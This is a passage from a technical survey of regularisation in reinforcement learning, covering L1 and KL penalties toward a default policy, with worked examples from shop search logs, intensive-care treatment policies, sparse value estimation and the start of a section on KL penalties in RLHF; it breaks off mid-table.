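A small handicap needs only slight confidence in the default, while ignoring the logs altogether makes sense only if A is better in more than three-quarters of states. The last column falls and then rises again, so a penalty can be too strong even when the default is usually right. (There is a formula for the best handicap, which belongs with the choice of penalty strength.)

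These figures assume that every gap is 0.02. The policy loses most advantages that are about as large as the handicap or smaller, but it keeps most larger ones. If B is better by 0.06, for example, the handicap raises the error rate only from 2% to 9%.

### The KL penalty and the soft Bellman equation

For the KL penalty, the default policy π₀ gives the preferred action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. Write Q(s,a) for the estimated reward of action a in state s plus the discounted value of the next state. As in the single-state case earlier, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Q/β), and the penalised objective at that policy equals β log Z. Applying this in every state gives

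$$v_s=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-v_s)/\beta}.$$

The first formula is a soft Bellman equation, with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. One can solve it by starting from any values and repeatedly computing the right-hand side for every state until the values stop changing. The second formula then gives the policy, whose probabilities already add up to one.

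The penalty has the same effect as adding β log π₀(a) to each action's reward and then applying ordinary entropy regularisation. With two actions, the handicap from the single-state case becomes β log((1 − ε)/ε), or about β log(1/ε) when ε is small.

Anyone who implements this from the paper has to correct equation 10, which gives the policy but mistakenly omits the division by β (κ in the paper). The paper's soft Bellman equation is right, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) includes the division in its general form of the policy. The omission matters a great deal when β is small. With β = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the setting that did best in the shop experiment below, if the non-preferred algorithm looks better by 0.05, the correct formula gives it practically all the probability, while the misprinted one gives it 51%. Gupta and colleagues must have used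 the correct version in their code, because choosing between the two algorithms almost at random would have given much worse results than they report.

### Two simulations

Gupta and colleagues first tested the penalties on invented MDPs, where they could calculate the true value of each learned policy. The smaller MDP has ten states in a row, the last of which ends the episode. Action 0 moves one state down with 35% probability and otherwise ends the episode. Action 1 moves one state up with 25% probability and otherwise ends it. Moving gives a higher reward than ending the episode, and action 0 is the better choice in every state. The planner was given the rewards but had to estimate the transition probabilities from 100 samples per state.

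Under the true model, action 0 is better by 1.7 to 6.5, in states worth 21 to 33. If each action has 100 samples, the standard error of the estimated gap is also about 1.7 in the state with the smallest gap, so the planner would choose the wrong action there about one time in six.

True performance rose as λ increased. Under the KL penalty, with β fixed at 0.25, it also rose as the default probability of action 1 fell from 50%. The benefit shrank with more samples. The simulation confirms that the algorithms work as derived. But the preferred action is right in every state, so an infinite penalty would have produced the perfect policy, and the simulation cannot show any harm from trusting the default.

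The larger simulation has 1,000 states, and the preferred action is better in 82.4% of them. Both rewards and transitions are noisy. Without a penalty, the policy took the other action in more than 30% of states, though that action was better in only 17.6%. Strengthening each penalty improved the policy up to a point, after which performance declined because the policy took the preferred action in states where the other was better. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern for the same reason.

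(The paper says that action 0 is the preferred action here, but the rewards it prints are higher for action 1 by 1 on average, with the same chance of continuing. Those rewards would make action 1 better in about four-fifths of states, so the write-up has probably swapped the labels. The comparison between penalised and unpenalised policies is the same either way.)

The running example suggests that a handicap of this kind would do harm when the default is right in fewer than 61% of states, but neither simulation includes such a default.

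### The shopping logs

The main experiment uses the search logs of a real online shop, with its 135,000 most frequent queries as states. The shop had used one search algorithm, ranker 1, in one period and another, ranker 2, in a later period. Gupta and colleagues knew that ranker 2 was better on average, so they made it the preferred action. They estimated a model from these logs, computed policies without discounting, and evaluated them on a second model estimated from other periods when the shop used the same rankers. The two models differed noticeably, with about 8% of the probability for a typical query going to different next queries.

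With the L1 penalty, the best policy came from λ = 0.02 and earned about 0.7% more than always using ranker 2. Larger values of λ made the policy choose ranker 2 for every query. With the KL penalty, the best setting was β = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which gave a gain of 0.69%.

As a belief about how often ranker 1 is the better choice, one in a hundred million is absurd. As part of a handicap, it is reasonable:

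$$\beta\log(1/\varepsilon)=0.001\times\ln(10^8)=0.018,$$

against λ = 0.02 for the L1 penalty. The two searches for a good setting had found almost the same handicap. If a query has an estimated value of 0.10 with ranker 2 and 0.13 with ranker 1, the L1 calculation values it at 0.110 and the KL calculation at 0.112, and both choose ranker 1.

For the second test, they kept these settings but used a new pair, ranker 2 and the more recent ranker 3, with ranker 3 as the default. They also tested one-shot policies, which compare only the immediate purchase rates and ignore the rest of the session.

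| Policy | Change relative to always using ranker 3 |
|---|---|
| Whole session, L1 penalty | +0.214% |
| Whole session, KL penalty | +0.207% |
| Whole session, no penalty | −0.1% |
| One-shot, with handicap | −2.92% |
| One-shot, no handicap | −6.33% |

Without a penalty, learning from the logs did slightly worse than ignoring them and using ranker 3 alone. The penalty added about 0.3 percentage points, enough to make the learned policy better. Planning ahead mattered far more, because a query such as "mens gifts" tends to start a long session, and a one-shot policy misses most of what happens next. The penalty recovered 3.4 points for the one-shot policy, more than ten times its gain for the policy that planned ahead. An infinite penalty would have brought the one-shot policy up to 0%, so the penalty used was still too small for that policy. A penalty that suits one way of estimating values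 may not suit another with larger errors.

### How far to trust the shop results

The 0.7% from the first test is probably too high, because Gupta and colleagues chose the best settings on the same data they used to measure the gain. The second test avoids this problem and is the better evidence. But it covers only one pair of rankers, and the results have no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the 0.2% gain. The paper was a poster at a workshop on reusing earlier work in reinforcement learning.

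A less obvious weakness is that each ranker was in use at a different time. Suppose customers buy more in the later period for reasons unrelated to search, adding 0.01 purchases to every query. This raises the newer ranker's estimates by 0.01 everywhere, which affects the policy exactly as a handicap of 0.01 on the older ranker would. If customers buy less, the best λ must be larger to compensate. Part of the best λ may therefore correct for the season instead of for noise. Evaluation on new periods has the same problem, since the rankers were again in use at different times. Randomly assigning customers to rankers within one period would remove the problem.

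The main practical difference between the two penalties is that the L1 policy always uses the same ranker for a given query, whereas the KL policy randomises. At β = 0.001 the KL policy randomises very little. It uses the non-preferred ranker 88% of the time when that ranker's estimated advantage exceeds the handicap by 0.002, and more than 99% of the time when the excess is 0.005. A designer can get more randomness with the same handicap by raising β to 0.01 and ε to 14%. In the running example, with a handicap of 0.02, raising β to 0.01 increases the error rate from 9% to about 12% where the default is better, but it also gives the shop data on both rankers for the same queries in the same week, which the original logs lacked.

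### A handicap for agents that operate screens

*Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same rule to visual agents, which are models that use a screenshot of a phone or computer to choose where to tap or what to type. The default is the action the agent would take anyway, and eight further samples from the agent supply alternatives. A separate model estimates the probability that each action is correct. The system replaces the default only if the default's probability is below a threshold and another action's probability is higher than the default's by a set margin.

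Over six test sets, this raised the share of correct steps from 60.7% to 65.4% for the agent GUI-R1-3B and from 46.7% to 58.8% for a weaker agent. Fan and colleagues chose the threshold and margin for each agent on a development set. They then reused GUI-R1-3B's values for other agents on live phone tasks and for robot pointing, with significant gains in most cases.

Most of the improvement came from the probabilities, though. When the team removed the handicap and always took the highest-scoring action, GUI-R1-3B's average success was about the same. With the handicap, the system changed far fewer steps. When the team applied the same rule to scores from other judging models, GUI-R1-3B reached only 61.9% to 62.8%. A handicap limits the damage from poor estimates, so it helps less when the estimates are good.

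### Is the handicap really Bayesian?

The MAP derivation of both penalties depends on Gupta and colleagues' assumption that the likelihood is the exponential of a policy's estimated value. An ordinary likelihood would describe how the logs were produced. Customers typed queries, the shop answered with whichever ranker it was using at the time, and some customers bought something. The policy the shop is now considering had no part in this, so it cannot make the logs more or less probable.

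The formula also contains a weight for each starting state, which the derivation allows to be any positive number. Doubling all the weights leaves the best policy the same but squares the ratio between any two policies' posterior probabilities. The posterior can therefore be used to identify a best policy, but not to judge how certain one should be about it. Another problem is that the prior depends on the data, because it weights each state by how often the policy visits it under the estimated transition probabilities.

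Similar objections apply to a wider family of methods that treat exponentiated reward as a probability. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, give a counterexample. One action gives a reward of 1. A second gives either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and the learner does not know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. The second action has a 50% chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0, so with ten actions and β = 1 the exponential formula gives it a probability of only 4%. A learner that can try the action once and remember the result loses a lot of reward by avoiding it. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) raises the same objection and describes the resulting posteriors as "invalid and arbitrarily poor".

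This failure would not hurt a shop that makes one decision from old logs, since avoiding an action with an expected reward of 0 is then correct. But exponentiated value still does not measure confidence, because it ignores the number of logged searches.

It also follows that one cannot infer the penalty's strength from the data through such a likelihood. Lakhani and Pienaar (2025), in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*, tried this with small neural networks that steered a drone or played tic-tac-toe. They constructed likelihoods that rose with the score and used a sampling algorithm to infer the strength of an L2 penalty from the training data. The inferred strength depended on how steeply they had made the likelihood rise, which was an arbitrary choice. When it was very steep, the algorithm just searched for the highest score, with almost no regularisation. Gupta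 and colleagues advise choosing the strength on a separate validation set, which avoids this difficulty.

### A worst-case justification

The handicap can also be justified without a likelihood. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, consider planning for the best worst-case value when the rewards are known only to within some range. They prove that this is the same as maximising the estimated value minus a penalty determined by that range. If the preferred action's reward is known exactly and every other action's true reward may be up to λ below its estimate, then in the worst case every departure loses λ, which is the L1 penalty.

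For the KL penalty, the range depends on the policy. In the worst case, each action's reward is below its estimate by β log(π/π₀). If the default splits 90/10 between A and B and the policy splits evenly, B's reward is 1.6β below its estimate and A's is 0.6β above, for an average loss of 0.51β, which is β times the KL divergence. This is a strange description of ignorance, because the true reward of a search algorithm does not depend on how often the shop plans to use it. But it resembles the winner's curse, because the assumed overestimate is largest for the actions whose probability the policy has increased by the largest factor.

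Derman and colleagues also show that this argument covers only errors in rewards. If the transition probabilities may be wrong, the worst-case penalty has to grow with the values of the next states. The penalty worked in the ten-state simulation because the preferred action was always right. This argument does not justify a fixed λ there, since all the noise was in the transitions.

A penalty can also come from a bound on how badly a policy might do in future. *Bayesian counterfactual risk minimization* uses such a bound to derive an L2 penalty on the distance between a policy's parameters and those of the policy that produced the logs.

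### Handicaps that depend on the amount of data

Using a single λ for every query has a drawback that doesn't appear in the running example, because all the queries there have equally noisy logs. If a query had a hundred times as many logs, its standard error would be 0.003. If B were truly better by 0.02 on that query, the shop would almost never make a mistake without a handicap. With a handicap of 0.02, it would still make a mistake half the time, however much more data it collected. By contrast, the cut-off in the Laplace example was λσ², which would have become a hundred times smaller.

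One alternative is pessimism, which makes the handicap depend on uncertainty alone. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the basic rule, which is to choose the option with the highest value of estimated reward minus α times its uncertainty. If the shop has 22,000 logged searches with A and 220 with B, their standard errors are about 0.002 and 0.020, so α = 1 gives B a handicap of 0.018. With 220 searches for each, the uncertainties cancel out and the error rate stays at 25%. Pessimism protects against actions the shop has rarely tried, but it does not use the knowledge that newer rankers tend to be better.

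Oren and colleagues combine a default with a correction for noise. They treat the true advantage of an action over the current policy as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and its estimate as that advantage plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule then shrinks the estimated advantage $\hat A$ by a factor that depends on the noise, and the KL-penalised policy becomes

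$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\cdot\frac{\hat A(a)}{\beta}\Big).$$

When the default almost always chooses A, this multiplies B's handicap by 1 + σ²/τ². With τ = 0.02 and a basic handicap of 0.006, B needs an estimated advantage of about 0.020 on a query with a standard error of 0.03, but only 0.006 where the standard error is 0.003. The shop keeps most of the protection on rare queries and gives up much less on common ones. Oren and colleagues derive from the noise how much β should differ between actions, but they still assume the exponential form that turns value into evidence, so β still has to be tuned.

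They tested the rule in 20 grid worlds, adding noise of known size to the exact values at each step of learning. It did better than the plain KL rule, always taking the highest estimate, and pessimistic versions of both. Pessimism gave no benefit in that setting. In Go on a 9×9 board, using it in place of the corresponding rule in an existing algorithm raised average playing strength across five training runs by 108 Elo points (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games). The rule also improved average results on four sets of recorded data from simulated robots, where they estimated the noise only roughly, from the disagreement between two value networks.

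Their paper does not cite Gupta and colleagues. In its grid-world and Go experiments, the default is the policy from the previous update, so it contains no outside knowledge about which action is better. The results support adjusting the handicap to the noise in each estimate, but they don't show whether a shop should use a handicap to back its belief in its newest ranker. That still depends on how often the belief is right.

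## L1 penalties on a policy's weights

A policy can compute its choice from a list of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. An L1 penalty can then apply to the weights instead of the probabilities of actions. A handicap on an action expresses a belief about which action is better, whereas an L1 penalty on weights expresses a belief that few inputs matter. If the penalty applies to changes from the weights behind current practice, it expresses a belief that few of those weights need to change.

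Take a policy for giving a drug that raises blood pressure. Let s be a patient's measurements and w the weights, and let the policy treat with probability

$$\pi_w(\text{treat}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot s}} .$$

A measurement with a weight of zero has no influence on the policy's decisions. If every weight is zero, the policy treats each patient with probability one half, so a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero makes random treatment the default. Pulling them towards the doctors' weights instead makes the doctors' practice the default.

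Soft-thresholding, the rule from the Laplace example, can be used with either default. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and the doctors' weight on blood pressure is −0.30. If the data give an estimate of −0.10, the penalised weight is −0.15. If the data give −0.27, the penalised weight is exactly −0.30, so the doctors don't need to change how they use blood pressure.

### Relative sparsity

Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2023), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, use the doctors' weights as the default. They first fit a logistic regression to the doctors' recorded decisions, which gives the weights $w_0$. They then choose the new weights to maximise

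$$\hat V(w)-\lambda\sum_k |w_k-w_{0,k}|,\qquad \hat V(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi_w(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{w_0}(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is what the doctors did for patient i and $r_i$ is the outcome. The ratio makes old records stand in for a trial of the new policy. If the doctors treated half of the patients like this one and the new policy would treat 75%, a treated patient's outcome counts 1.5 times and an untreated patient's 0.5 times. This works only if the doctors sometimes chose each option for every kind of patient, and if the records include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome.

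The doctors' weights stay fixed in the second step, because a penalty that moved both sets of weights towards each other would distort the description of current practice.

With two weights, all the points at a given L1 distance from $w_0$ form a diamond centred on it. At each corner of the diamond, only one weight differs from the doctors'. The best policy within the diamond often lies at a corner, so the penalty leaves many weights unchanged. The corresponding region for a KL penalty has no corners. A KL penalty would keep the new policy's decisions close to the doctors', but it would usually change every weight a little, and the doctors would have to examine all the changes.

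L1 also shrinks the changes that it allows, and Weisenthal and colleagues show that this shrinkage is essential here. Without a penalty, the best policy treats a patient with certainty whenever treatment helps on average, and the logistic formula reaches certainty only with infinite weights. With L1, any λ above zero keeps all the weights finite. Statisticians often regard shrinkage as a defect and would rather penalise only the number of changed weights (an L0 penalty), if that were easier to compute. But if a penalty selected the blood pressure weight and then left it free, the weight would grow without limit. At a weight of 50, a blood pressure one standard deviation above average would add 50 to the sum, and the doctors' other weights, such as 0.4 for lactate, would hardly affect the decision even though they were unchanged.

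### Simulated and real patients

To test the method, Weisenthal and colleagues simulated 500 data sets of 1,000 patients with nine measurements each. The simulated doctors used only the first two measurements. Treatment raised blood pressure by an amount that depended mostly on the second measurement (initial blood pressure) and slightly on the first. They set λ by a clinical rule that required about one changed weight and a clear improvement on the doctors' results.

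Average final blood pressure rose from 67.6 under the doctors' policy to 74.1 under the new one. The settings imply that treating everyone would have given about 81, so the penalty prevented about half of the possible gain but kept the new policy closer to the doctors'. The method changed the weight on initial blood pressure in 97% of the data sets, the weight on the first measurement, which was correlated with initial blood pressure, in 27%, and each of the seven irrelevant weights in 10% to 12%. More than half of the data sets had exactly one changed weight, as intended, but the average was about two changed weights per data set.

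The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Weisenthal and colleagues used about 4,700 intensive-care patients whose mean arterial pressure had fallen below 60 mmHg. The decision, fifteen minutes later, was whether to give vasopressors, which constrict the blood vessels, for the next fifteen minutes. The reward was the blood pressure at the end of that period. The policy's nine inputs included blood pressure, heart rate, lactate and urine output.

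Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the estimated final pressure was 57.5 under the doctors' policy and 59.9 under the penalised policy, a difference of more than two standard errors. The two policies differed only in the weight on blood pressure. Doctors tended to treat the patients with the lowest pressure, so the weight in their policy was negative. The policy with the highest estimated reward would treat everyone and had a positive weight. The penalised policy was in between, with a weight near zero.

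A doctor can examine a single changed weight, and this one looks suspicious. Weisenthal and colleagues point out that patients with sepsis may have lower blood pressure than patients who are bleeding, and may respond less to the drugs. The records did not identify these groups, so the positive weight may reflect the cause of the low pressure rather than the effect of treatment. The reward also left out deaths and the drugs' side effects, including organ damage. More records of the same kind would fix neither problem. Staying near the doctors' weights limits the effect of both problems to the extent that the doctors considered the cause of the low pressure, the risk of death and the side effects.

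The study is weaker evidence that the penalty prevents overfitting. In the simulation, average value was higher without a penalty. In both data sets, the value on held-out patients matched the value on training patients and did not rise and then fall as λ changed. Weisenthal and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy was not overfitting. With nine weights and thousands of patients, there was little overfitting for a penalty to remove, and the benefit was instead a policy that doctors could check.

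### How certain is the changed weight?

The first paper gave no valid confidence interval for a changed weight, because without a penalty the best weight is infinite. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2026), in *Inference for relative sparsity*, solve this by dividing the work between two penalties. They maximise

$$\hat V(w)-\beta D(\pi_{w_0}\,\|\,\pi_w)-\lambda\sum_k c_k\,|w_k-w_{0,k}| .$$

The forward KL term shrinks the policy towards the doctors' and keeps the weights finite, so the L1 term only has to select which weights may change. To guide that selection, the method first fits the weights with the KL term alone, then sets each $c_k$ to one over a power of the distance between that fitted weight and the doctors'. The less a weight moved in the first fit, the heavier its L1 penalty.

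Selection brings back the winner's curse, since a weight can pass the test because chance exaggerated its estimate. They therefore select the weights on one half of the patients and estimate them again on the other half, with all unselected weights fixed at the doctors' values. In 500 simulated data sets where the doctors' weight was 0.2, the intervals behaved roughly as they should:

| KL strength β | Weight that the method aims at | Average estimate | 95% intervals that contain the target | Width of interval |
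|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −6.33 | −6.35 | 98% | 2.82 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 95% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 93% | 0.25 |

The target depends on β and changes sign between β = 3 and β = 6. An interval therefore covers the sampling error for one chosen β, but not the uncertainty about which β to choose.

On the intensive-care data, now with two treatment decisions per patient, the method again selected only blood pressure. Its new weight was 0.132, with an interval from −0.136 to 0.400. The doctors' weight was −0.070. Since the interval contains both zero and the doctors' weight, it gives little assurance that the doctors should change anything. (The paper puts the number of patients at 11,715, but its data splits add up to 4,704, close to the number in the first study.)

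### L1 penalties on estimated values

Researchers in reinforcement learning had used L1 penalties on weights for years before this, mostly to estimate values. Their methods approximate the value of a state or an action by a weighted sum of features and derive a policy from the values. Each weight is zero by default, so a designer who does not know which features matter can include hundreds and use the penalty to remove most of them.

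The Bellman equation makes this harder than ordinary regression, because the quantity to predict contains the weights being estimated. LARS-TD, which Kolter and Ng introduced in 2009, looks for weights that reproduce themselves. Starting from such weights w, one computes the reward plus the discounted value of the next state for every recorded step. L1-penalised regression (the lasso) on those targets then returns the same w. Painter-Wakefield and Parr (2012), in *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

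$$w=\arg\min_u\;\|R+\gamma\Phi' w-\Phi u\|^2+\lambda\|u\|_1 ,$$

where R lists the recorded rewards, Φ the features of the recorded states and Φ′ those of the states that followed. The ordinary lasso is a convex problem, so a standard algorithm will find the best answer. Finding this fixed point is not a convex problem, and LARS-TD can fail to find it.

Painter-Wakefield and Parr got the benefits of sparsity without an L1 penalty. Their simpler method repeatedly adds the feature most correlated with the remaining error and never removes one. It has no general guarantee of finding the right features, and they constructed a five-state example in which it picks a useless one first. But in a 50-state chain with 1,000 features, it first picked the three that could reproduce the true values exactly, using only 200 sampled transitions. It was also faster and more accurate than the L1 methods on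 several benchmark problems.

Petrik, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes*, avoided the fixed point by using linear programming. The true optimal values are the lowest values that satisfy

$$v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{t}P^a_{st}\,v(t)$$

for every state and action. In a large problem, one can impose this condition only at sampled states, and a flexible set of features may then give absurdly low values everywhere else. Petrik and colleagues therefore require the absolute weights to add up to at most ψ, leaving out the weight on a constant feature because a constant does not affect the policy. A smaller ψ corresponds to a larger λ.

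The program then provably always has a finite solution. If rewards, transitions and features change smoothly between states, the possible constraint violation at unsampled states grows in proportion to ψ and to the distance from the nearest sample, regardless of the number of features. A small ψ limits this violation but may exclude good value functions, so the error bound is lowest at an intermediate ψ.

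In a chain of 200 states, the unpenalised program improved at first as the team added features and then became much worse, while the penalised one did not deteriorate. In a pole-balancing problem with features based on 650 sampled states, the penalised method kept about 25 non-zero weights and, after 50 training episodes, nearly always balanced the pole for the maximum of 3,000 steps. An established method, least-squares policy iteration, had needed 450 episodes to average 2,500 steps. In a bicycle-riding problem, the penalised method usually reached the goal after 500 episodes, while the older method needed 1,500 to reach it more than 80% of the time.

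These comparisons give the penalised method two advantages. It received a sample of every action at each visited state, so it had more data per episode. Petrik and colleagues also tried several values of ψ on these two problems and kept the one that gave the best policy, which a hospital or a shop could not do without testing each policy on real people.

Hao, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient*, analysed a method that estimates the value of a given policy from old records. Lasso fitted Q-evaluation starts with all weights at zero, computes targets from the current weights, fits new weights by lasso, and repeats with fresh data each time. Suppose that only s of d features affect the transitions. With N recorded steps, the error is then at most of order

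$$\frac{s}{C}\sqrt{\frac{\log (d/\delta)}{N(1-\gamma)^5}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. C is small when the data hardly distinguish the relevant features from combinations of others. Going from a thousand features to a million raises this bound by at most 41%, because d appears only in a logarithm. The corresponding bound without sparsity grows with the square root of d, which increases about 32-fold. In a preliminary experiment with Mountain Car (a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill) and 800 features, the lasso version had a clearly smaller error than the unpenalised one, averaged over 20 runs.

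### Why the bias on large weights matters

Soft-thresholding subtracts the same amount from every surviving weight, including large, well-supported ones. In value estimation, this bias can accumulate, as Hao and colleagues warn, because each round of fitting uses values that the previous round has already shrunk. For example, a state that always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 0.1 each time has a true value of 10 when γ = 0.99. If every round subtracts 0.01 from the estimate, the estimate settles at (0.1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.99) = 9, which is 1 too low.

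Adding useless features increases the bias, because the cut-off has to exceed the largest weight that noise alone is likely to produce. With d useless features and a standard error of σ, this largest weight is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln d}$. For σ = 0.1, it is 0.21 with ten features and 0.37 with a thousand. A real weight of 1.0 then shrinks to 0.79 with ten features and 0.63 with a thousand, even though the evidence for it is the same.

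One remedy is to use L1 only to choose the features, then re-estimate their weights without it. Hao and colleagues do this and prove a sharper error bound, provided every relevant feature has a large enough effect for the first step to detect.

Another remedy is a penalty that stops growing. The minimax concave penalty on a weight x is

$$h(x)=\int_0^{|x|}\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{u}{\tau}\Big)\,du .$$

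The minimax concave penalty behaves like L1 near zero, but each further increase in a weight's magnitude adds less to the penalty, and increases beyond τ add nothing. With a cut-off of 0.37 and τ = 0.8, an unpenalized estimate of 0.3 becomes zero, 0.5 becomes 0.24 (L1 would give 0.13), and 1.0 stays at 1.0. As a prior, it makes all weights larger than τ in magnitude equally plausible, whereas a Laplace prior makes larger weights less plausible.

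*Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Suzuki and Slavakis, 2025) uses a version of this penalty in the LARS-TD fixed point, one that behaves like ordinary L1 along directions where the data carry too little information. Suzuki and Slavakis tested it on a chain of 20 states with up to 1,000 irrelevant features, averaging over 30 trials. With many irrelevant features, LARS-TD and another L1 method estimated the true values better than unpenalised least squares, and the new penalty did much better than both. It also remained accurate with few samples.

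Suzuki and Slavakis (2026) report similar gains on three benchmark tasks in a longer version of the work, *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions*. They also explain why errors of this size matter for the policy. In the usual analysis of methods that alternate between estimating values and improving the policy, the final error can be up to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the error of each estimate, or 180 times for γ = 0.9.

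The drawback is a harder optimisation problem. The 2025 paper stated that the algorithm converges to a solution whenever one exists. The 2026 paper guarantees this only under an additional condition, and otherwise proves a weaker result about where the iterations end up. The 2025 experiment also measured errors in value with every method tuned for its best performance, whereas a designer without the true values would have to tune both τ and λ on noisy data.

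### Pulling weights towards each other

Zero is a poor default when the designer has chosen inputs that all matter. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, assume instead that the designer knows the direction of each input's effect and has no strong view about which is most important. In the game of Tetris, for example, most players would agree that holes in the stack of blocks are bad. One reverses the sign of the harmful inputs so that all the weights should be positive, and then penalises the differences between weights:

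$$\lambda\sum_{i<j}(w_i-w_j)^2 .$$

As λ grows, all the weights approach a common value that the data determine. An L1 version would penalise $|w_i-w_j|$, but Lichtenberg and Şimşek used squares because the solution then has a simple formula.

With p uncorrelated, suitably scaled inputs, equal weights are a better default than zero weights, giving a smaller expected error, if $p\bar w^2>\sigma^2$, where $\bar w$ is the mean of the true weights and σ² is the noise variance. Suppose ten of 20 inputs have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of −1. The mean is zero, so equal weights only add noise. If the designer knows the direction of each input's effect and reverses the signs of the ten inputs with negative weights, the mean becomes 1 and the left side becomes 20, so equal weights do better if σ² is below 20.

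In simulations with 20 inputs and true weights between 2 and 8, the method predicted better than the lasso on small training sets, and better than a lasso that was also given the signs of the weights. Its relative advantage shrank as the weights became more unequal or their signs less certain. Lichtenberg and Şimşek then used the method to learn Tetris, treating each move as a choice among the possible placements of a block. The method again outperformed the lasso when the signs were known. The L1 prior was wrong for Tetris, since a player has good reason to think most of the usual inputs matter.

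### Correlated inputs, units and many small effects

L1 is unreliable at choosing between correlated inputs. Suppose two monitors record the same blood pressure. A policy can put a weight of 0.4 on one of them or 0.2 on each. Both options have the same L1 norm, so small errors in the readings determine which monitor the policy uses, and a different sample of patients could reverse the choice. The 27% selection rate for the first measurement in the relative sparsity simulation is partly due to a mild form of this problem. Hao and colleagues' bound also becomes useless as C approaches zero, and they prove that no other method can entirely avoid the dependence on C when learning a policy. A zero weight therefore does not show that an input is irrelevant. Weisenthal and colleagues recommend repeating the selection on many random splits of the data. A small L2 penalty also helps, because it is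 lower for 0.2 on each monitor than for 0.4 on one.

The L1 penalty also depends on the units of each input. A creatinine level of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre. If a hospital switches to micromoles per litre, the same policy needs a weight 88 times smaller, and L1 penalises it 88 times less. The choice of unit therefore affects whether creatinine stays in the policy. The usual solution is to divide each input by its standard deviation. In relative sparsity, this has to happen before estimating the doctors' weights, so that their weights and the policy's weights apply to the same scaled inputs.

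Many small effects are a more basic problem, because they contradict the prior. If 100 independent inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 0.04, together they contribute a standard deviation of 0.4 to the sum. With a cut-off of 0.05, L1 would set all 100 weights to zero even if the estimates were perfect. It would only shrink a single weight of 0.30 to 0.25, although that input contributes less than the 100 combined. L2 or a pull towards equal weights suits such a problem better. L1 does less harm here when the default weights come from current practice, because the policy then misses 100 small improvements but keeps using the inputs.

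### Neural network policies

These results all come from linear models, where each weight belongs to one input. In a neural network, an input reaches the output through many weights. If the first layer has 64 units, an L1 penalty removes an input only when all 64 of its connections become zero. A designer who believes that few inputs matter should penalise each input's connections as a group, which pushes all 64 to zero together.

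Using an existing network as the default is harder. In a common type of network, each unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes it on unchanged otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit and its constant term by ten, and dividing the weights out of it by ten, leaves the policy exactly the same, but the new network's L1 distance from the original can be large. A small change to one influential weight, on the other hand, can alter decisions in many states. An L1 penalty on the distance between two networks is therefore a poor measure of how differently they behave. A KL penalty compares the probabilities that the two networks give to each action, so it does not depend on how the weights produce them.

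## KL penalties on language models: what they compute and how to implement them

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a KL penalty compares the probabilities that the trained model and the default assign to those tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from checkable answers, a program replaces the reward model and returns 1 if a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Both methods maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the default.

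The action is now a whole response y to a prompt x, and its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})} .$$

Small changes therefore add up. If training doubles the probability of each token in a 100-token response, that response incurs a penalty of 69β.

### The default as prior, the reward as evidence

As in the single-state case, the best policy is $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

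Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The default is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence of π from π*, so training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution the model can represent.

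Suppose the default gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 1, the evidence factors are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the default probabilities gives 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27, and dividing by the total gives 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. At β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 7.4 and 55, and the third response becomes the most likely.

| β | Probabilities of the three responses | Average reward | KL from the default | Average true reward if the third response is really worth 0 |
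|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
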